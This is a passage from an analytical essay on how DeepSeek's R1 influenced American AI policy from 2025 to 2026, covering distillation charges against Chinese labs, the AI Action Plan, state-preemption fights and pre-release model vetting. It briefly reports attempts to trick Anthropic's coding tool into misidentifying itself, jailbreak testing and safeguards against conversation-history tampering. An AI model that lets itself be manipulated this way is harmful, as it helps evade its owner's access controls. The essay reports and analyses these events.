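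The agencies describe the other companies' copying as more recent and, in some cases, closer to the current frontier. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that seemed to erase the American lead in July 2026. They also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. If the account of Kimi K3 is right, Chinese models seemed close to American ones in 2026 partly because of data from American models, and efficient Chinese engineering explains less of that closeness than it seems to.

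China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but it doesn't address the charge that the companies hid their identities to use models whose owners had refused them access.

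The threat of countermeasures may be one reason the government did little beyond issuing warnings. It could have put the accused companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which Americans can't export controlled goods without a licence. By mid-October it hadn't done so, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still a bill in November. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026) supports both the bill and Entity List sanctions because they would give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

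The companies acted against copying sooner than the government did. In October 2026 Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude and added technical safeguards against them, including limits on how users can alter a conversation's history. American companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models from copying, so this part of the security claim depended less on the government than the chip controls did. But the companies can't stop copying alone if a blocked customer can return through a reseller or another company's cloud service.

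Some evidence suggests that the safeguards work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because distillation had become harder. The new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

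This is close to what the security claim predicts, but it comes from anonymous sources, and the forecasts about rented chips were made a week after the rule took effect. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, Zhipu has again found a way to do more with fewer chips.

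## Which reading shaped the rules for American AI developers?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, which left American developers with almost no federal rules written for them. For more than a year afterwards, the administration and its allies tried to stop the states from writing their own, often citing competition with China. In the spring of 2026, the White House began to consider checks on new American models that went further than Biden's order had, because it was worried about how good those models had become at breaking into computers.

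### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what should be in it. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Commenters included Google, several think tanks and a media trade group, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited DeepSeek but drew different lessons from it.

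Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI as its vice president for global affairs, said that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". He rated R1 itself "at best on par with several US models" and used it mainly as a reason to make the legal changes OpenAI wanted.

Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and argued that China would benefit from them, because a state can enforce its laws against an American company much more easily than against a Chinese one. He proposed that companies that chose to share information about their models with the federal government be protected from state rules on the safety of the most advanced models, such as those in California's bill SB 1047. The point about enforcement is a good one, since California would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek. But R1 was no evidence that state laws had slowed OpenAI down, because the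 governor had vetoed SB 1047 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination had not yet taken effect.

Lehane also wanted the government to protect American companies' right to train on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and Americans couldn't, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." DeepSeek is weak support for this argument. It turned V3 into R1 through practice on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require novels or newspapers, although V3 may well have learned from copyrighted text before that. Newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over its training data, so the company would have asked for this protection even without R1.

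Third, he used DeepSeek as a security warning. He called the company "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and asked the government to test foreign models for backdoors. He offered no evidence of the subsidies or the control, and DeepSeek's known funding came from a hedge fund. He also wrote that R1's willingness to explain crimes such as intellectual property theft reflected the Communist Party's attitudes, and linked to Cisco's jailbreak test. Meta's Llama, an American model, failed that test almost as often as R1, so the result is weak evidence of the Party's influence.

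Anthropic (2025) used R1 to argue for government testing. Its early evaluations found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic granted that R1 wasn't yet capable enough to endanger national security, but argued that the next model might be, and that the government needed people and computers ready to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic", soon after release. It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute for this purpose. It also said that developers, including itself, should have to test their models if evidence of critical risks emerged.

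Anthropic's other requests followed from the security claim. They included controls on the H20, more money for the bureau that enforces export controls, and closer work between AI companies and the intelligence agencies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* describes OpenAI's warnings as mostly political and economic.

### What the White House accepted

The Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025 and doesn't mention DeepSeek. Its introduction, signed by Sacks, OSTP's director Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, declares a race for "global dominance" and quotes Vance's Paris speech on the danger of onerous regulation (The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)). The table compares the main requests with the text that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces:

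| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on the safety of advanced models | OpenAI | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they hand out AI funding |
| Protect training on copyrighted works | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Test foreign models for backdoors and malign influence | OpenAI | Accepted, in almost the same words |
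| Keep the government's testing centre and expand its work | Anthropic | Accepted, as voluntary work with developers |
| Require testing if evidence of critical risks emerges | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Enforce chip controls better | Anthropic | Accepted, with location checks on chips and more monitoring abroad, but no promise of money |
| Make foreign AI projects an intelligence priority | Anthropic | Accepted |
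| Write security standards for AI computing clusters | Anthropic | Accepted only for military and intelligence data centres |

Anthropic said afterwards that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted stricter export controls and transparency standards for developers. The overlap doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced the recommendations, because several think tanks wanted the same things and some of the requests were easy for the administration to grant.

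The plan's stance on regulation is firm but less sweeping than Sacks's was in January. The White House wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This complaint about rules that might have come later is much easier to defend than Sacks's claim that the order had already hamstrung American companies. The plan told agencies to find federal rules that hindered AI and change or repeal them. It asked them to reopen the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements with the same aim. It also said that Washington should not interfere with states that passed "prudent laws", but did not define "prudent".

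The plan also contains much that Biden's officials could have endorsed. It blames slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly on "distrust" and on the lack of clear standards for managing risk, which is the domestic half of the trust claim. It calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, because the military can't rely on a model whose behaviour it can't predict. It also gives a reason to test American models first, which is that the United States leads, so the dangers found in its models probably show what its adversaries will soon have. Officials acted on that idea within a year.

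The plan's section on open-weight models looks the most like a response to DeepSeek. The White House wrote that open models could become global standards in business and research and so had "geostrategic value", and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some in the administration feared that China was benefiting from what Americans shared. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had pushed hard for it. OpenAI's Lehane mentioned in passing that the country needed both open and closed models, and Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain weights. The support more likely came from the man who wrote the plan's draft.

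### Dean Ball's part in the drafting

Ball, who had defended open weights and chip controls in his January essay on R1, joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk. He told Lawfare that he took the job knowing that much of it would be leading the drafting of the AI Action Plan. In an interview published as Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that he had "held the pen" for most of the process. The lead drafter decides what to do when two agencies want different wording. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it. White House offices saw the whole draft about a month ahead, and the agencies saw it only at the end.

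Ball also said that by late April, when he had been at the White House for a couple of weeks, the text was about 75% the same as the final version. He said most of the research behind it dated from before he joined, and he called the White House a poor place to develop new ideas. He found a small share of the public comments extremely useful, for example on power for data centres.

If this account is right, Ball's views before April help explain how R1 affected the plan. The plan's open-weight section makes nearly the same argument as his January essay, that Chinese companies would supply the world with open models if Americans didn't.

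Some officials dispute his account. SmarterX summarises a 2026 New York Post report in which three anonymous officials said that Ball had exaggerated his role and described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas people regularly ignored. By then Ball worked for OpenAI and had quarrelled in public with senior members of the administration. In August 2025, before any of this, MeriTalk credited him with a large role. His version is more believable, though nobody outside the White House can check who wrote which paragraph, and the three men who signed the plan could strike out anything they disliked.

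### Three attempts to override the states

OpenAI noted in a footnote to its submission that preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, "will require an act of Congress." This explains much of what followed, because the administration could pressure the states without Congress but couldn't cancel their laws.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, a month after Adam Thierer had proposed a moratorium at the House hearing on DeepSeek. Ted Cruz of Texas was its main champion in the Senate. He argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to regulate as Europe does. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did campaigners for child safety and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

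That vote is the clearest test of how much the China argument could achieve on its own. It came less than six months after R1, when people in Washington still often cited DeepSeek and Republicans controlled both chambers. The moratorium gave senators who feared China a way to act on that fear, and all but one of them rejected it. Some objected only to the details, since the moratorium was very long and offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, but supporters of deregulation had chosen those terms.

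The Action Plan, published three weeks later, threatened states' funding instead. In November 2025 Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill then failed too, and on 11 December he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and agencies to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also called for a bill that would override state laws except on matters such as child safety.

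By 2026, lawmakers seeking preemption were offering more in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports, and four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups also opposed it, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

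In September, Senate negotiators went much further with a draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

| Date | Proposal | State laws | New federal duties for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate struck it out, 99 to 1 |
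| December 2025 | Trump's order | Lawsuits and loss of some funding | None | In force, but can't cancel a state law |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | No laws on model development for three years | Disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits twice a year | House Democrats rejected it |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overridden | Duty of care, and the government can block a release | No agreement before the midterms |

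The September draft would have given the federal government a power that Biden did not claim in his order. Supporters of a single lenient national rule had most reason to fear roughly this outcome, because a federal law strict enough to win Democratic votes could cost developers more than the state laws it replaced.

Trump still opposed regulation that month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the last week before the Senate left for the elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing dealt with electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the Congress elected in November to want heavier rules and to face a presidential veto. Preemption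 is therefore about where it was in January 2025, with both sides favouring a national standard but not agreeing on what it should require.

### The laws that states passed anyway

California and New York passed AI laws, as Ball had predicted in January 2025, though the laws were milder than he feared. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

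Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act is similar to California's SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 53 uses the same training-compute threshold that triggered a report under Biden's executive order. DeepSeek's work fell below it, so a company repeating that work in California would have had nothing to file.

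Neither law makes a developer wait for approval. A company that already tests its models and writes up the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, mostly has to publish its commitments and keep them. This bears on the cost claim. Newsom signed SB 53 eight months after R1. If R1 had convinced California's politicians that any safety law would hand the race to China, he would have had a good excuse to veto it, as he had SB 1047. But SB 53 was a much lighter bill than SB 1047, partly because of the fear of driving away developers.

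### What changed in 2026

The administration's turn towards oversight began with an American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls it "the first model to trigger panic" and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model before release, with a working group of officials and technology executives to design the process.

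The order that Trump signed in June was softer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which the government can see top models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Lawfare therefore calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. This arrangement is the closest the United States has come to the Chinese approval process that delayed Baidu's chatbot in 2023.

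China was probably part of the reason officials acted, since Axios mentions Chinese laboratories racing to catch up and export controls concern what foreigners can obtain. But the order of events suggests that officials were responding mainly to the American models themselves. DeepSeek released V4 in the same month as Mythos, and CAISI judged V4 eight months behind the best American models, yet the panic was about Mythos. Both the executive order and the action against Anthropic came before Kimi K3, the Chinese model that did most to revive the fear of losing the lead.

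The earlier hostility between the administration and Anthropic makes the government's motive harder to determine. Two months before the Axios report, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", but by May the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, which is further evidence that the government wasn't simply trying to punish Anthropic.

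A 30-day wait is small beside the lead it might endanger. With CAISI's estimate of eight months:

30 days ÷ 240 days ≈ 0.13, or about one eighth of the lead

Releasing every American model 30 days later would shrink the public lead by one month. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because a company can keep building its next model while officials review the last one. Sacks estimated the lead at three to six months, so the loss would be between a sixth and a third of it, which an accelerationist could reasonably call serious. The loss would be larger if officials finished late.

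Lehane had offered to let the government examine OpenAI's models in exchange for relief from state laws. By the summer of 2026 the government was examining them, but California's law was still in place.

### Kimi K3 and the quarrel over Chinese models

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators again said the American lead was over. Sacks had blamed American regulation for DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but that explanation was harder to repeat after eighteen months of Trump's own policy. In July 2026, officials in the administration were debating what to do about Chinese models.

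Ball, who had just joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, predicted that the administration would create legal uncertainty for companies that used Chinese models, because this would be "their best strategy". Sacks, now an outside adviser, asked whether Ball was promoting regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company (here OpenAI) from competition. Ball replied that he was making a forecast and didn't think the policy was a good idea. He also said agencies such as the Pentagon had already sent regulated companies a message by banning Chinese AI for their own staff. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the bans had come from a "democratic process" and called Ball a "supreme village idiot". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports the exchange without mentioning Kimi K3, so the quarrel may have been about Chinese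 models in general.

Sacks was consistent in judging rules by their effect on American companies. He disliked rules in 2025 because they might hold those companies back, and this one because it might protect one of them. But Ball's forecast has held up, since by November the administration was considering a rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

Lawmakers had been leaning the same way since R1. After a House hearing in June 2025, a member asked Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, in writing how Congress could "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems" before they spread in the United States. The question didn't cover American systems. Many politicians saw R1 as a reason to test other countries' models, and didn't think seriously about testing American ones until Mythos prompted them to.

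### What the public wanted

Polling shows little sign that DeepSeek made Americans less keen on regulation, though it is a rough guide. Gallup surveyed about 3,000 adults in the spring of 2025, a few months after R1, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on competition with China. Asked to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

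Gallup asked this question only after R1, so the answers can't show a change. Pairing safety with data security may also have raised the first figure, because almost everyone wants their data protected. The Pew Research Center's surveys allow a comparison over time. Pew asked more than 5,000 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In August 2024, 51% were more concerned, and in June 2025 it was 50%. The question is about mood, and someone can be worried about AI and still want America to build it first. But if R1 had frightened people into wanting fewer restraints, the figure would probably have moved by more than one point.

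This helps explain the 99 to 1 vote, in which senators were choosing between an argument about China that mostly persuaded people in Washington and rules that most voters wanted.

### What R1 added

The deregulatory reading describes federal policy well from January 2025 to the spring of 2026, but R1 explains little of that policy. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order and called for an Action Plan before the uproar over R1, and Thierer had been calling for a moratorium since 2024. R1 added urgency. Thierer could put his proposal to a hearing named after DeepSeek, and OpenAI could tell the White House that the lead was narrowing and be believed. That urgency may have helped the moratorium pass the House, but not enough for it to become law.

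Without R1, the cuts to federal rules would almost certainly still have happened, and so would the fight with the states. The evaluations of Chinese models might have come later or been less prominent, since both OpenAI and Anthropic used R1 to argue for tests of foreign models. The passage on open weights is the part most likely to have been shorter or missing, because before R1 few people in government thought that free Chinese models could become the world's standard. R1 therefore influenced the plan most clearly on a subject that divides accelerationists from many safety advocates, and on which the White House did little. Beyond better access to computing power for researchers and start-ups, the passage mainly instructed the Commerce Department to "convene stakeholders" to help smaller businesses adopt open models. Sixteen months later, the House committees still couldn't find an American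 open model that competed with the Chinese ones.
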